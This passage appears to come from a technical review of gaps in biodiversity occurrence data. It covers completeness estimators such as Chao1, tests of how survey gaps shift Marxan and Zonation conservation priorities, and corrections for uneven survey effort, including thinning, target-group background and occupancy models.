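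GBIF staff are working on the same problem at the national level. *Community Metrics* (Rodrigues and Waller, September 2026) proposes a set of measures that includes the growth in recorded species over time. Venezuela has far fewer recorded amphibian species than neighboring Colombia. Rodrigues and Waller take this as a sign of gaps in Venezuela's data, because the difference is larger than they would expect from natural variation alone. They concede that good measures of survey effort are still lacking, which makes it hard to tell a poorly surveyed place from one with few species. GBIF's *2026 work programme* includes a campaign to republish existing data sets with an extension for ecological inventories, which can describe how a survey was done.

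### Estimating how much is missing

Inventory completeness is the share of a place's species that have been recorded. Ecologists estimate the unknown total from how often the recorded species turn up. If a survey keeps finding species not yet on its list, many more probably remain to be found.

A common method is the Chao1 estimator, named after the statistician Anne Chao. Let S be the number of species recorded, *f*₁ the number recorded exactly once and *f*₂ the number recorded exactly twice. Then

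estimated total = S + *f*₁² / (2*f*₂).

Suppose botanists have recorded 40 plant species in a valley, 12 of them once and 4 twice. The estimated number of unseen species is 12²/(2 × 4), or 18. The total is therefore about 58, and the inventory is about 69% complete.

The result is a lower bound. Suppose the number of records of each species follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events, with a mean λ that differs between species. Across all species in the valley, the expected number with no records is Σe^(−λ), the expected number with one is Σλe^(−λ), and twice the expected number with two is Σλ²e^(−λ). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the second sum is at most the product of the other two, so the expected number of unseen species is at least the square of the expected number seen once, divided by twice the expected number seen twice.

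The true number can be much higher than the estimate. If the valley had 58 ordinary plant species, as estimated, and another 200 so elusive that each had a 1% chance of being recorded, an average of two elusive species would appear, once each. The botanists would then have recorded 42 species, 14 of them seen once, and the estimate would rise to 66.5, while the true total would be 258.

Chao1 is also unreliable when there are very few records. If no species has been seen exactly twice, the formula divides by zero. A corrected version replaces the last term with *f*₁(*f*₁ − 1) / (2(*f*₂ + 1)), which gives 53 species in the valley instead of 58. This version always produces an estimate, but it may be meaningless. Five records of five different species give an estimate of 15, the most that any five records can give, even in a rainforest. A single record gives an estimate of one species, so the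 inventory appears 100% complete. An analyst who ran this formula on every 5-kilometer cell in GBIF would get that result for more than a quarter of the cells with data.

Repeat sightings can make a survey look more complete than it is, because volunteers often go to see a rarity that somebody else has reported. If they did so for four of the 12 plants seen once, *f*₁ and *f*₂ would both be 8, the estimated total would fall to 44, and estimated completeness would rise from 69% to 91%, even though nobody had found a new species. Misidentifications usually raise the estimated total, because a wrong name tends to appear only once. Enough of them may push the estimate above the true total.

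### Completeness across Europe and the world

Chao1 requires reliable counts of individuals, and a related estimator requires records of which surveys found each species. GBIF often has neither. García-Roselló, González-Dacosta and Lobo therefore used accumulation curves in *Geographic biases undermine environmental representativeness of European biodiversity data*. These curves plot the number of species found against the number of records. A curve flattens as further records add fewer new species, and the level it approaches is the estimated total. They fitted a curve for each of 20 classes in each of 7,274 cells covering Europe and some neighboring areas. A cell of this size would be about 55 kilometers across at the equator. They called a cell well surveyed for a class if the species recorded there made up at least 90% of the estimated total.

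| Class | Records (millions) | Species recorded | Well-surveyed cells | Share of environments represented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 318.2 | 1,663 | 2,908 | 83% |
| Amphibians | 2.2 | 184 | 1,573 | 81% |
| Centipedes | 0.1 | 48 | 91 | 29% |
| Insects | 93.0 | 57,646 | 29 | 19% |

Insects have almost a thousand times as many records as centipedes but fewer than a third as many well-surveyed cells. Much of this is due to the number of species, since a cell with a dozen centipede species is far easier to survey fully than one with thousands of insect species. The rest is due to records being concentrated in a few places and groups, where adding more does not improve coverage elsewhere. Hughes and colleagues report that 26% of all insect records in GBIF come from the United Kingdom, and that three programs on moths and butterflies supplied 72% of those.

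This is why the number of records is a poor measure of coverage. A new record improves coverage if it adds a species to a place's list or helps to show that the list is nearly complete, but many records do neither. GBIF's holdings grew more than fivefold in the decade when the covered share of land doubled. At sea, some of the apparent growth comes from electronic tags. Large parts of the Southern Ocean look well covered because of signals from a few animals, mainly elephant seals. Dasgupta and colleagues are more hopeful that growth in records will improve maps of sparsely recorded species, but they too say that accuracy depends on sightings from hard-to-reach places.

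The choice of records also affects the audit's results. Herrera‐Lopera and colleagues assessed amphibians worldwide in hexagons about 220 kilometers wide. They used only museum specimens, to reduce misidentification, and counted each collection year as a separate event. They called a hexagon well sampled if its accumulation curve had a final slope of 0.05 or less, which means roughly that another record had at most a 5% chance of adding a species. By that standard, 40% of the North American region was well sampled, but only 2.5% of sub-Saharan Africa and 1.5% of tropical Asia. In the region made up of Europe, North Africa and most of Asia, 88% of the area had too few records for an estimate. Yet the European study, which included sightings, found 1,573 well-surveyed cells for amphibians. A planner whose species models use sightings should include sightings in the audit too, or it will show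 gaps that the models' data do not have.

Where a reliable species list exists, a simpler method is to compare the records with it. Hughes and colleagues did this with lists from the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which assesses extinction risk. In at least 43 countries, GBIF had no records for a quarter or more of the native amphibian species. For birds, the same was true of only five countries. The comparison favors GBIF because the study did not remove introduced species from GBIF's counts.

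### Comparing surveyed and unsurveyed environments

A species model can fill in unvisited places if people have surveyed similar ones, so the next step is to check whether the well-surveyed cells include the full range of climates and terrain. García-Roselló and colleagues compared every cell with the well-surveyed ones on 36 variables, including temperature, rainfall and elevation. If a cell fell outside the surveyed range on even one variable, they counted its environment as unrepresented. The last column of the table above gives the share of cells that were within the range on all 36.

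The well-surveyed cells average 10.8% of the total but represent only 54% of Europe's environments, because they cluster in the north and west. A random 5% of the cells would represent about 92%. For well-recorded classes, the unrepresented environments lie mostly in the far north and east of the continent. For the other classes, they extend to the Mediterranean, which has more species that surveys could miss.

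The test checks each variable separately, so it can pass a site with a combination of conditions that nobody has surveyed. For example, if botanists have surveyed a hot, dry plain and a cool, wet hill, a hot, wet valley passes. An analyst can catch the more obvious cases by plotting pairs of variables that matter to the species, such as temperature against rainfall.

### Marking cells as unknown

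The last step is to record the result so that later software cannot misread it. El-Gabbas's files contain a zero wherever there are no records, and he warns that these zeros describe sampling and do not mean that species are absent. If a planner loaded the 1-kilometer map of species numbers without changing the zeros, the optimizer would treat 95% of the land as having no species.

Cells without enough data should be coded "unknown" separately for each group, because no cell in Europe is well surveyed for all 20 classes. Herrera‐Lopera and colleagues use three labels: well sampled, under-sampled and data gap. They apply the third only where IUCN range maps show that amphibians should occur, so that ice sheets and the driest deserts do not count as gaps. However, experts drew those maps partly from the same records, so a place where nobody has looked for amphibians may be missing from both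 the maps and the records.

A cell should be labeled "empty" only if someone searched it with a suitable method and found nothing. Establishing that requires a survey that reports its effort and the searches that found nothing, but most occurrence records come from people who wrote down only what they saw.

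## Testing whether survey gaps change conservation priorities

A map of unknown cells shows where the data are thin, but a planner also needs to know whether better data would change the plan. Ecologists test this by deleting some records from a well-surveyed region and planning again.

This degrade-and-rerun test has five steps:

1. Choose a region and a group of species with nearly complete records, and treat those records as the truth.
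2. Run a planning program on them to get a reference plan.
3. Delete records in a pattern that resembles real gaps, such as heavier deletion farther from roads.
4. Run the same program, with the same settings, on the records that remain.
5. Check the new plan against the complete records, counting the sites it uses and the species it really protects.

The test also needs two comparisons. Biased deletion shrinks the data as well as skewing it, so the analyst should delete the same number of records at random to see how much of the change is due to quantity alone. Many different sets of sites can be equally good, so the analyst should also measure how much plans differ when they all use the complete records.

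### How Marxan and Zonation use the data

Ecologists have run most of these tests with two programs. Marxan, which Ian Ball and Hugh Possingham developed at the University of Queensland, searches for the cheapest set of sites that meets a target for every species, such as one site each or 10% of each species' range. *Integrated conservation of linear heritage landscapes from a biocultural diversity perspective*, a study of an ancient trail in China, writes out the quantity that Marxan minimizes, which is in essence

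cost of the sites + penalties for missed targets + *b* × length of the boundary,

where a larger *b* favors more compact reserves. The usual search method is simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a set of sites and accepts some changes for the worse early on, so that it doesn't settle too soon. Runs can end with different sets. *Multi-scale multi-level marine spatial planning*, an application in South Africa, used both the cheapest set found and a sum over all the runs, which shows how often Marxan chose each site.

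Marxan tends to select sites that complement each other. Suppose site A has an aloe, a heath and a protea, site B has an iris and a lily, and site C has only the protea. Sites A and B together cover all five species. If nobody has recorded the protea at A, Marxan has to add C, a third site that protects no additional species. If nobody has recorded the lily anywhere, Marxan has no target for it, and the plan protects it only because B was selected for its iris.

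Zonation ranks every cell in a landscape by conservation priority without requiring targets. As El-Gabbas, Gilbert and Dormann (2020) explain in *Spatial conservation prioritisation in data-poor countries*, it starts with the whole landscape and repeatedly removes the cell whose loss would do the least harm. The last cells left have the highest priority. One removal rule favors cells with many species. The other, core-area zonation, values a cell by the species that has the largest share of its remaining range there, so it protects the best places for each species even if few others live in them.

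The two programs therefore respond differently to gaps. If the target is one site per species, Marxan can lose most of the records of a common plant and still have dozens of sites to choose from. Losing the last record of a rare plant, however, removes that species from the plan's goals. Zonation usually works from maps made by species distribution models, and any change in a species' mapped range changes the value of each cell. If a bird lives in 1,000 cells, each has 0.1% of its range. If the model misses the 500 cells in the poorly surveyed east, Zonation gives those cells no value for the bird, and each western cell's share doubles to 0.2%.

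### Proteas in South Africa

The most careful test is by Grand, Cummings and colleagues (2007), in *Biased data reduce efficiency and effectiveness of conservation reserve networks*. They used the Protea Atlas, for which 478 volunteers spent ten years recording the protea family at the southwestern tip of Africa. They removed hybrids, planted specimens and similar records, which left 375 species and subspecies. They kept only the 9,016 surveyed sites and treated the atlas as complete.

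They then deleted records in three ways:

- **Fewer records far from roads.** Sites far from minor roads kept fewer of their records, as if botanists had visited them briefly and overlooked some plants.
- **Fewer sites far from roads.** Distant sites were less likely to appear at all, but those that did kept every species.
- **Fewer small populations.** Every record of more than 100 plants stayed, and smaller populations dropped out at random, more often the smaller they were.

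The road deletions left about 30% of the records, and about 90% of those were within 2 kilometers of a minor road, compared with 52% in the full atlas. Deleting small populations left about 60% of the records. Grand and colleagues repeated each deletion 1,000 times and matched every result with a random sample of equal size. They ran Marxan 1,000 times on each of the 6,001 data sets, with a target of one site per species and the same cost for every site.

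With complete data, 96 sites were enough to protect all 375 species and subspecies. With biased data, Marxan needed 9 to 17% more sites, or about 105 to 112, to cover fewer species. The biased records omitted 4 to 21 species (1 to 5%) entirely. On average, the networks included two of these missing species by chance after the road deletions and none after the deletion of small populations. All the other figures are medians. More sites were needed for the same reason as with site C in the invented example: a site with incomplete records seems to cover fewer species than it does.

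Random deletion did less damage, losing only one to three species even when just 30% of the records were kept. A random 60% of the records contained 99.7% of the species and gave networks only 5% larger than the ideal. Where the records come from therefore matters a great deal for finding species. The species most often lost had small ranges, narrow habitat needs and sparse populations. Road-biased deletion removed more of these species than deleting small populations did, even though deleting small populations targeted sparse ones directly. Under road bias, a plant confined to one remote valley can lose all its records at once. But the road deletions also removed more data, so the study cannot establish which type of bias is worse.

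The choice of sites was much more sensitive to the amount of data. The table shows the rank correlation between how often Marxan chose each site with complete data and with reduced data, where 1 means that the order of the sites did not change. It also shows the average number of sites chosen in all 1,000 runs, which was 46 with complete data.

| Deletion | Rank correlation, biased | Rank correlation, random | Sites in every run, biased | Sites in every run, random |
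|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small populations | 0.47 | 0.57 | 57 | 52 |
| Fewer records far from roads | 0.30 | 0.36 | 63 | 61 |
| Fewer sites far from roads | 0.31 | 0.40 | 60 | 57 |

Random deletion alone produced most of the drop in the correlations, and bias made the drop larger. Missing records also made more sites look indispensable, probably because a species with only one record left can meet its target only at that record's site.

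Reserve plans can choose different sites and still protect every species. Grand and colleagues measured overlap as the number of sites in both plans divided by the number in either. Among 32 alternative plans made from the complete data, all of which protected every species, the median overlap was 0.43, so two plans of 100 sites each would share about 60. Between plans from reduced and complete data, the median overlap was 0.11 to 0.25, or about 20 to 40 shared sites out of 100. Some of that disagreement is harmless, so the missed species and extra sites are better evidence of damage. Both are modest in percentage terms, but the missed species include many of those that most need a reserve.

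### Blackbirds and an artificial border

Grand and colleagues ran Marxan directly on species records. *Effects of occurrence data density on conservation prioritization strategies* (Cobos, Nuñez-Penichet and colleagues, 2023) tested a process with an added step, in which records are used to build species models and Zonation is run on the resulting maps. The study used the 21 species of New World blackbirds in the contiguous United States because birdwatchers record them so thoroughly. Cleaning reduced 10.7 million eBird records from the breeding season to 532,906, with at most one per species in each 4-kilometer cell.

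The team made plans from all the records, from a random 10% and from a random 1%. They also split the country down the middle, at about 102 degrees west, and kept all the records on one side and 1% on the other, thinning the east in one version and the west in the other. Two oriole species had only one record left in some of these data sets, so the team dropped them from all the plans to keep the comparison fair. The comparison therefore leaves out the two species that thin data affected most.

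With all the data, the priority areas were in California, New Mexico, Minnesota, northern Iowa and along the Gulf Coast into Florida. With only 1% of the eastern records, the area along the Gulf Coast and into Florida was no longer a priority. In both border versions, priorities moved toward the side with more data, most visibly in Texas. The priorities changed because the models cut off the ranges of widespread birds at the border, as in the example of the 1,000 cells, and the species maps never showed more than seven species in one place in the poorly recorded half.

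One exception to this shift was part of the central Midwest, which had very low priority when the east had all its records and very high priority when the east had only 1% of them. Thinner data had raised the priority of a place on the poorly recorded side. The Gulf Coast and Florida area also disappeared when the team cut records to 10% everywhere, so a contrast between regions is not the only possible cause. Chance may also explain some of the changes, because Cobos and colleagues describe one random sample for each treatment, whereas Grand and colleagues drew 1,000.

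When the data were cut uniformly to 10%, the map of species per cell looked much the same, but the priorities made from the same models looked different. Someone who checked only the species map before planning could therefore miss the change. With 1% of the data, the priority areas formed odd north-to-south zigzags.

An American ornithologist would notice a blackbird range that stopped at a straight line through Kansas. Cobos and colleagues point out that people may miss a similar break in the range of a less familiar species, especially in a plan that covers hundreds of species. Bird records differ sharply across some real borders, including those between the United States and Mexico and between South Africa and its neighbors. Thinning the records on the side with more of them can help, but when the contrast is extreme it may not be possible to thin them enough.

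### Why costs and existing reserves hide the effect

Cobos and colleagues repeated every plan with two more maps. One showed existing protected areas, which Zonation used as the starting point, and the other showed land that people had altered heavily, which it penalized. The plans then looked more alike, but the team concluded that the extra detail had obscured the problem without solving it.

Existing reserves that every plan must include can make two plans look more alike than they are. Suppose two plans each choose 100 new sites and have 20 in common. They share 20 of the 180 sites chosen, an overlap of 0.11. If both must also include the same 100 existing reserves, they share 120 of 280 sites and the overlap rises to 0.43, although they agree no better than before about where to put new reserves. An analyst should therefore compare only the sites that the program was free to choose.

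Costs have a similar effect, because every version of the plan uses the same cost map. *Not all data are equal* (Kujala, Lahoz-Monfort and colleagues, 2018) calculates how strongly each input affects a site's score when the score is the sum of the species values divided by cost. If there are *n* equally weighted species maps, adding one more changes the score by about 1/*n*. Across 39 published studies, the average number of maps of species and other natural features was 741, and the studies that used costs had about two cost maps each. Changing the values in one species map by 50% would alter a typical site's score by less than 0.1%, while the same change to one cost map would alter it by about 21%. In a simulation with ten species, adding an eleventh hardly changed the ranking of sites (the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98), but adding a first cost map could nearly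 reverse it (a correlation of −0.81).

Gaps in species data can still matter, because the figure of less than 0.1% is for an error in only one map. A survey gap affects many maps in the same place. If all 741 maps are too low by half in a remote valley, the valley's total is also too low by half. The calculation also uses simple addition, and Kujala and colleagues note that programs that seek complementary sites are more sensitive to species data.

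Some of the added stability is real, because no planner will choose a cell in the middle of a city, whatever lives there. But costs and reserves do not restore the missing part of a bird's range. To find out how much protection was lost because of a gap, the analyst has to use the complete species maps to count what each plan protects.

### Studies that found smaller effects

El-Gabbas and colleagues ran Zonation 2,560 times for Egypt, using every combination of several choices, such as the group of animals (butterflies, reptiles, mammals or all three), the type of species model and whether to correct for observers' tendency to survey near roads, cities and existing reserves. They measured how much of the species' ranges fell in the top-ranked 17% of the country. Among the data and modeling choices, correcting for survey effort had the second-largest effect, after the choice of animal group.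 The removal rule mattered much less. The top sites were still surprisingly similar across all the runs, which the researchers took as a sign that their final recommendations might be fairly robust.

This is useful evidence about the program's settings but weaker evidence about survey gaps. No complete survey of Egypt exists to check the plans against, so the program scored each plan using its own maps. The team also modeled only 178 species, leaving out 76 that had too few records. Because all 2,560 runs lack those 76 species, agreement among the runs cannot show that the plans are good for them.

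Hermoso, Kennard and Linke (2013), in *Data Acquisition for Conservation Assessments*, question whether extra data are always worth having. They modeled the distributions of 70 freshwater fish species in northern Australia and treated the resulting maps as the truth. Then they rebuilt the maps from a random 15%, 55% and 85% of the surveyed areas and ran Marxan with a target of 10% of each species' range. With more data, more species reached their targets, but the plans became less efficient, in that each site contributed less to the average species.

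This seems to contradict the protea study, in which missing data made plans less efficient. The results probably differ because the plans included different species. With 15% of the data, Hermoso and colleagues could model only 47 species, and a plan that leaves out the 23 rarest fish needs less land. For those 47 species, efficiency rose with more data. The overall loss of efficiency came from adding the rare species, whose poor maps made Marxan select more land than they needed. Hermoso and colleagues recommend directing new surveys at such species. They deleted data at random, so the study does not measure the effect of uneven surveys.

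It also reveals an error that a planner could easily miss. Suppose a fish lives in 200 river catchments but the model finds it in only 80. A target of 10% is then 8 catchments instead of 20, and the program can report success even though the species gets less than half the protection it should.

Gaps also affect some sites in a region more than others. De Ornellas, Milner-Gulland and Nicholson (2011), in *The impact of data realities on conservation planning*, deleted records from Florida's natural areas inventory, both at random and in ways that exaggerated its existing biases. Some valuable sites whose value came from a few important records were more sensitive to these deletions than sites with many. Bias toward certain groups of species affected site values more than bias toward threatened species did.

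### Recent tests and machine-learning planners

Researchers have so far tested machine-learning planners in other ways. *Improving biodiversity protection through artificial intelligence* (Silvestro, Goria and colleagues, 2022) introduced CAPTAIN and reported that it consistently outperformed existing software on simulated and real data. In the 2026 runs on New Zealand's waters, Quintero Ossa and colleagues varied the severity of simulated disturbances, such as marine heatwaves, but not the survey data behind the species maps. Each version's final species counts were identical across ten disturbance patterns, but this is not evidence that the plans would still work if the maps changed.

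The same experiment does show that plans can differ substantially without changing the score. Two versions of the planner differed by 48% in the cells they protected, but both left no species Endangered and almost the same number Critically Endangered. Both protected the small areas that matter most to highly threatened species, and their choices differed elsewhere. A test of survey gaps would need to allow for such differences between plans, as Grand and colleagues did with their 32 alternative plans.

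Testing CAPTAIN also requires a stricter separation of data than testing Marxan does, because CAPTAIN learns in a simulated world. In the restoration version described by Silvestro and colleagues, the program observes a simulated landscape in which species spread and die over 30 steps, and it learns which areas to restore. If the analyst degrades the maps that define this world, the program will be trained and scored on the same gaps. A sound test would use degraded maps for training and score the program's choices in a second simulation built from complete maps.

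Other recent work covers parts of the problem. The 2026 benchmark by Arens and colleagues compares species models under uneven sampling but doesn't use the resulting maps to make conservation plans. Hanson, McCune and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing the credibility of conservation plans through citizen science*, planned for 14 threatened plants in southern Ontario. Some of their plans relied on species models, and others favored sites where someone had confirmed the plant, since officials and landowners may trust a sighting more than a prediction. Plans that used confirmed records from both experts and volunteers were moderately more credible, by the researchers' measure, and cost slightly more. However, favoring confirmed sites pulls a plan back toward surveyed places, even where a model has filled the gaps.

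### How far the results extend

A degrade-and-rerun test needs nearly complete data to start with, so researchers have run it on proteas, birds and fish but cannot run it on most insects, whose data have far larger gaps. Even the reference data are imperfect. Grand and colleagues had to discard the sites that nobody had surveyed, and the ranges treated as true in the Australian study were predicted for 11,508 catchments from surveys in 498.

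The simulated gaps are also simpler than real ones. Hickisch, Hodgetts and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of publication bias on conservation planning*, mapped biodiversity research papers by province worldwide. Papers were scarce under much the same conditions as GBIF's records, such as poor roads, poverty and armed conflict. Many of the provinces where poor access matters most are in Central Africa and the Amazon region. A whole province may therefore lack data on nearly everything, which is a more severe gap than having fewer protea records away from roads.

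*Identifying knowledge gaps in biodiversity data and their determinants* (2026) notes that real observers also tend to visit places where they expect many species, and that conservation priorities could be too high or too low as a result. If their expectations are right, unvisited places have fewer species on average than a test that deletes data based on roads would imply, and the plan loses less than the test suggests. The plan loses more if war or distance has kept people out of species-rich forest.

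An agency can test the effect of survey gaps in its own region by deleting records from the best-surveyed district until its gaps match those elsewhere. If a plan for that district based on the remaining records misses species or needs many more sites, the regional plan probably has the same fault. If the plan changes little, that is reassuring only for the kinds of species that were well recorded there.

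## Correcting species records for uneven survey effort

An agency whose plan fails a degrade-and-rerun test can try to correct its records before paying for new surveys. Most corrections start from an equation that van Merriënboer, Harrell and colleagues (2026), in *OCELOT*, apply to 100,000 species at once:

expected records of a species at a place = suitability × effort.

Suitability here means how readily a species occurs at a place. Effort covers how often people visit the place and how easily they notice and identify the species. Records alone cannot separate the two, so every correction needs either an assumption about effort or extra data on it.

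### Thinning crowded records

Thinning deletes records from crowded places so that the rest are more evenly spread. The usual version sets a minimum distance and removes records from the densest clusters until no two are closer than that. Environmental thinning groups records by conditions such as temperature and rainfall and keeps one from each group. *GeoThinneR* (2026), which introduces faster thinning software, describes spatial thinning as a widely used step in species modeling.

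Thinning assumes that records cluster where observers went. If a hillside has a hundred orchid records because most of the region's orchids grow there, thinning deletes correct information. It also adds no information about unvisited places, since a valley with no records still has none afterward.

Thinning evens out the data but also shrinks it. *Thinning occurrence points does not improve species distribution model performance* (Ten Caten and Dallas, 2023) therefore compared thinning with deleting the same number of records at random, using four modeling methods on 436 mammal species from the Americas and 500 simulated species. Thinned records gave no better models than randomly reduced ones, even for simulated species with clustered records. Both kinds of thinning generally made the models worse, especially at larger thinning distances.

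Lamboley and Fourcade (2024), in *No optimal spatial filtering distance for mitigating sampling bias*, looked for a distance at which thinning records corrects sampling bias. They simulated two species across Europe, skewed the records toward roads or toward part of the climate range, and tried 36 distances up to 1,000 kilometers. In many cases thinning made no difference or made the results worse. It helped for the more adaptable species when the records were numerous and strongly biased. But that improvement kept growing with distance, so no distance was best, and so few records remained that the maps had very low accuracy.

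An older comparison, *Mapping Species Distributions with MAXENT Using a Geographically Biased Sample* (2014), was more favorable. It ranked five corrections and found that systematic sampling, a form of thinning, had the best mean rank, 2.1. But a good rank shows only that the other corrections did worse, so the corrected map may still be poor.

Losing records does less harm when there are millions of them. Before training a deep-learning model, Arens and colleagues merged records of each plant species within 1-kilometer cells, which reduced 90 million records to 57 million. The model's AUC rose from 0.823 to 0.847 for seldom-recorded species in thinly surveyed ranges, but fell from 0.838 to 0.833 for often-recorded species in well-surveyed ones.

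Researchers can also reduce the weight of places with many records without deleting as much data. Van Merriënboer and colleagues weighted each cell by the square root of its number of records, so a cell with 10,000 records counted 100 times as much as a cell with one. They tested the model on regions left out of training, using a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking of places. Square-root weighting scored 0.115, while weighting by the number of records and weighting all cells equally each scored 0.107.

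For a rare species, thinning can use up most of the data. *Updated chorology, habitat ecology, conservation assessment and habitat suitability of Centaurea jankae* (2026), on a rare knapweed, began with 293 records and had 27 left for the model, although part of the drop may be due to a smaller study area. A species with fewer records than the minimum for modeling is left out of the plan. An analyst with independent test data can check whether thinning worked by repeating Ten Caten and Dallas's comparison with random deletion. If random deletion gives equally good maps, thinning has not corrected for uneven survey effort.

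### Comparison points with the same bias

Most species records show only where people found a species, so models compare those places with a sample of other places, called background points. Modelers commonly draw these at random from the whole region. If botanists mostly work near roads, the records will then tend to be closer to roads than the background points are, and the model will predict the species wherever conditions resemble a roadside.

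In *Sample selection bias and presence-only distribution models*, Phillips, Dudík and colleagues (2009) proposed drawing background points with the same bias as the species records. Analysts seldom know the survey effort exactly, so they used as the background all records of a target group, meaning species that people record by similar methods, such as birds or vascular plants.

In an invented example, a valley suits an orchid twice as well as a roadside does, but botanists put ten times as much effort into surveying the roadside.

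| Place | Effort | Suitability for the orchid | Orchid records | Records of all plants | Orchid's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roadside | 10 | 2 | 20 | 500 | 4% |
| Valley | 1 | 4 | 4 | 50 | 8% |

The raw records favor the roadside by five to one. The orchid's share of all plant records correctly favors the valley by two to one, because effort appears in both halves of the ratio and cancels:

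(orchid suitability × effort) / (total suitability for all plants × effort) = orchid suitability / total suitability.

Survey effort cancels out of the ratio only if it varies from place to place in the same way for every species in the group. A general preference for orchids does little harm because it raises their share of records by a similar factor everywhere. But the ratio will be wrong if roadside visitors photograph only orchids while botanists in the valley record every species.

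The model should also include any condition that affects both survey effort and where the species lives. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a pioneer plant that is especially common on disturbed ground near roads and towns, where people also survey most. Without a variable for disturbance, the model will overpredict the plant in undisturbed places with the same climate.

The correction can't be calculated where nobody has surveyed the group. If the valley has no plant records, the orchid's share of them is 0/0, which is undefined. The model can only extrapolate from surveyed places, and Phillips and colleagues advise strong caution about such predictions, especially where conditions are unlike any in the surveyed area. *Species distribution modelling of benthic amphipod crustaceans in the deep North Atlantic* (2025) gave never-sampled cells a negligible but nonzero chance of supplying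 background points, which keeps those cells in the calculation but adds no evidence about what lives in them.

Phillips and colleagues tested the correction by modeling 226 species from six regions and checking the maps against separate surveys that recorded absences as well as presences. The average AUC rose for all four modeling methods, for example from 0.728 to 0.757 for Maxent. The choice of background mattered about as much as the choice of method. In South America the average fell slightly for two of the methods, but the drops were small enough to be due to chance.

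The largest gain was for the golden-crowned kinglet in Ontario, where most records come from the populous south. The Maxent model's AUC for the bird rose from 0.338, which is worse than guessing, to 0.841. But the corrected map still strongly predicted the bird in the province's far northeast, where there was little evidence of breeding. Arens and colleagues also found a gain in a deep-learning model of plants, where the average AUC was 0.801 with random background and 0.855 with target-group background.

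Before applying the correction, an analyst can estimate how much it is likely to matter by training a model to distinguish the group's recorded sites from random points. An AUC near 0.5 means that the records cover the region's environments fairly evenly. The AUC was 0.947 for birds in Ontario and 0.705 for plants in New South Wales, and the correction tended to help more where the AUC was higher. A high AUC can also mean that the group lives in only part of the region.

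The result is harder to check without a separate survey. When Phillips and colleagues scored Maxent on how well it distinguished presences from random points, the correction appeared to lower the AUC from 0.820 to 0.717.

Dubos, Préau and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the effect of sample bias correction in species distribution models*, studied a similar correction that draws comparison points according to their distance from roads and towns. For 64 vertebrate species at three European sites, ordinary accuracy scores showed no significant effect. The researchers then compared the difference between corrected and uncorrected maps with the differences between repeated runs of the same model. By this measure, the correction had a strong effect on most species at one site. A strong effect could make the maps better or worse, but tests with simulated species confirmed that the correction improved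 them at that site, as long as the environmental variables that mattered to the species did not follow the same pattern as the bias.

### Repeat visits and missed species

Occupancy models use surveys in which people visit each site several times and also report the visits that found nothing. They separate two probabilities: ψ, the chance that a species occupies a site, and *p*, the chance that one visit to an occupied site detects it. The chance of finding nothing in *K* visits is

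ψ(1 − *p*)ᴷ + (1 − ψ),

because the species may be present and missed every time, or it may be absent. If *p* is 0.3, three visits miss a present species 34% of the time (0.7³), and seven visits miss it 8% of the time (0.7⁷).

Repeat detections make it possible to estimate *p*. Suppose a frog lives at 60 of 100 ponds and observers visit each pond three times. On average they will detect it once at 26.5 ponds, twice at 11.3 and three times at 1.6, so a simple count gives about 39 occupied ponds. The number of ponds with two detections divided by the number with one is

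3*p*²(1 − *p*) / 3*p*(1 − *p*)² = *p*/(1 − *p*).

Here the ratio is 0.43, so *p* is 0.3. Three visits detect the frog at about 66% of the ponds where it lives, and dividing 39.4 by 0.657 gives the true value of 60.

A planner can use the same figures to calculate the chance that a pond where nobody saw a frog still has frogs. That chance is 34% after three visits and 11% after seven. The planner can enter these probabilities instead of zeros.

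The calculation assumes that frogs neither colonize nor leave ponds between visits, that observers identify them correctly, and that detection is equally likely at all occupied ponds or varies only with recorded factors such as weather. Suppose instead that *p* is 0.5 at half of the occupied ponds and 0.1 at the other half. Observers will find frogs at about 34 ponds, and the formula will give an estimate of 44 occupied ponds instead of 60.

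This failure would be hard to notice in the data. Among 100 ponds, the fitted model would predict three detections at 2.7 ponds, and observers would record three at 3.8. More visits, or a second survey method such as testing the water for DNA, would give a better chance of detecting the failure.

Rare species often produce too few detections for these methods. Multispecies occupancy models estimate many species together, so that each species' estimate also draws on data from the others. Cotterill, Keinath and Graves (2025) note in *When Do Single‐Species Occupancy Models Outperform Multispecies Models?* that this can give more accurate estimates from less data, but that the advantage depends on the amount of data, among other things. Sharing data this way shrinks estimates toward the group's average, which can inflate the estimated detection rate of an unusually elusive species and make it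 look rarer than it is.

Most of the records in GBIF cannot support an occupancy model, because they do not include the visits that found nothing.

### Adding structured surveys to opportunistic records

Volunteers' records cover many places, but the effort behind them is unknown. A combined model fits these records together with data from structured surveys, which cover few places but have recorded effort. The model assumes that the same map of habitat suitability underlies both data sets and that unknown effort affects only the volunteers' records.

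Suppose surveys with equal effort find 20 patches of a heath in a lowland district and 20 in an upland one, while volunteers have logged 90 in the lowland and 30 in the upland. This implies that the volunteers' effort was about three times as high in the lowland. The model can apply that factor to other plants that volunteers record in the same way, including some that the surveys missed. The surveys are needed because volunteer records alone can't separate how much of a plant is present from how often it gets recorded.

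The surveys need not be evenly spread. Phillips and colleagues simulated a species in Ontario and sampled the south 50 times as intensively as the north. A model trained on 200 presences and the recorded absences still produced a map much like the true one, but when random background points replaced the absences, the map was only weakly related to the true one. The first model was accurate despite the uneven sampling because the surveys reached the whole province, if thinly, and because, among sites with the same environmental conditions, the chance of being sampled did not depend on whether the species was present.

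Models that combine volunteers' records with survey results can go wrong if the surveys omit part of the region, or if the volunteers' records date from before a forest was cleared and the surveys from after. The volunteers' records may also outnumber the survey results so heavily that they mostly determine the fit. An analyst can leave some of the surveys out of the fitting and compare them with the model's predictions district by district. If the predictions are too low mainly where volunteers seldom go, some of the bias remains.

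*Tighnari v2* (2026), a deep-learning model of plants, shows how much opportunistic records can differ from survey data. In its opportunistic data, the most common lists contain a single species, 70% of species appear fewer than 50 times, and 5,000 species appear only once. The developers added inferred species to make the lists more like survey lists. This resemblance does not show that the additions are correct, and a single record of a species provides very little basis for inference.

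### Modeling thousands of species together

A single deep-learning model can cover thousands of species. Patterns learned from the climate and soils that suit common plants may help it map a related plant with few records. But common species supply most of the training data, so the model may fit them at the expense of the rest. *Applying the maximum entropy principle to neural networks enhances multi-species distribution models* (2024) observed that nobody had yet corrected deep-learning species models for survey bias, and proposed a way to include target-group background.

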